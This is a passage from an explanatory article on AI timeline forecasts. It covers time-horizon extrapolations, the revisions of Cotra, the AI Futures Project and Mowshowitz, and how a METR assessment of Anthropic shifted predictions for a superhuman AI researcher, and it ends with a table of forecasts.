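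The starting point is nearly as uncertain as the pace. Naam cites a chart in which Todd estimates, by extrapolating from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Starting from 35 hours, a working month is 2.3 doublings away, or nine months if each doubling takes four months. OpenAI's records of its own staff's tasks imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes in October 2026. From there, a working month is 6.2 doublings away, or 25 months at the same pace.

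The same records imply that the 50% horizon rose from 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes in seven months, a doubling time of just under five months. At that rate, OpenAI's agents would reach a 50% success rate on its month-long tasks in about two and a half years, in the spring of 2029.

At 80% success, the calculation is too sensitive to small changes in the data to base a forecast on. A rise in the horizon from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months would put month-long tasks about 18 years away. A slightly lower success rate on the longer tasks would have made the fitted curve steeper and raised the second figure to 24 minutes, which would put month-long tasks less than six years away. Naam is right that reliable work looks much further off than benchmark charts suggest, but the public records don't show how much further.

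A month-long horizon would mean success at only half the tasks of a certain kind, so it would not be human-level intelligence.

### How forecasters have moved

A forecast can get the causes of AI progress roughly right and still be far off on timing. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers would be able to afford it, allowing for better algorithms. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had shortened it to 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of Cotra's assumptions held up well but that the date still came out about twenty years too late.

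The AI Futures Project regularly publishes revisions to its forecasts, so its changes of mind are easier to follow. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group had come to expect less help from AI in research before coding was fully automated.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved its forecasts back towards earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI good enough at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, the group reported that its dates had moved only slightly earlier,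 but that it was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November had a much larger effect. According to Mowshowitz, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The group named METR's report as the biggest influence. If METR's estimates are right, the speedup of research by AI is about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

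The group's two largest revisions thus both depended on estimates of how much AI helps with research. The group moved its forecast later when it expected AI to help less, and earlier when METR estimated that AI was already helping a lot. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to trends accelerating as they did. By the rule above, an event that unlikely can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by as much as 25, which can justify a large revision. Whether it does here depends on how strongly the hypothesis predicted the acceleration and whether the acceleration really happened. The public can't fully check whether it happened, because Anthropic redacted the best evidence.

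Mowshowitz saw less reason to move and made only minor changes to his forecast, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months and he had already taken it into account. Evidence that a forecaster has already counted has a likelihood ratio of 1 the second time, so it doesn't change the odds. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, though he would be surprised not to see something close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's records of how much research Claude leads. Todd projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and considers near-full automation plausible at the end of that year.

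According to *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, the pace of progress at that time suggested a median of three years to AGI, even though the paper predicted that the pace would slow.

The broader panels were much more cautious, at least earlier in the year. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) in April and May 2026. Their median forecast was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had two relevant questions open in July.

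| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Lifland | Before METR's report | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
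| Lifland | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Automation of all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The panel and Metaculus figures in the table are older than METR's assessment, so they can't reflect it. The forecasts also concern different milestones. The Institute's AGI has to excel in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Lifland's researcher only has to take over one kind of work. Someone could accept Lifland's date and still expect the Institute's milestone many years later if they thought AI research is unusually easy to automate and that automating it won't quickly solve everything else.

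The people who have changed their forecasts most are a small group. Mother Jones points out that those most worried about extreme risks from AI form a close circle, and that even most of them expect such risks to be a few years away rather than a few months. Many of them reacted to the same report within days of one another, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Cotra herself said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.
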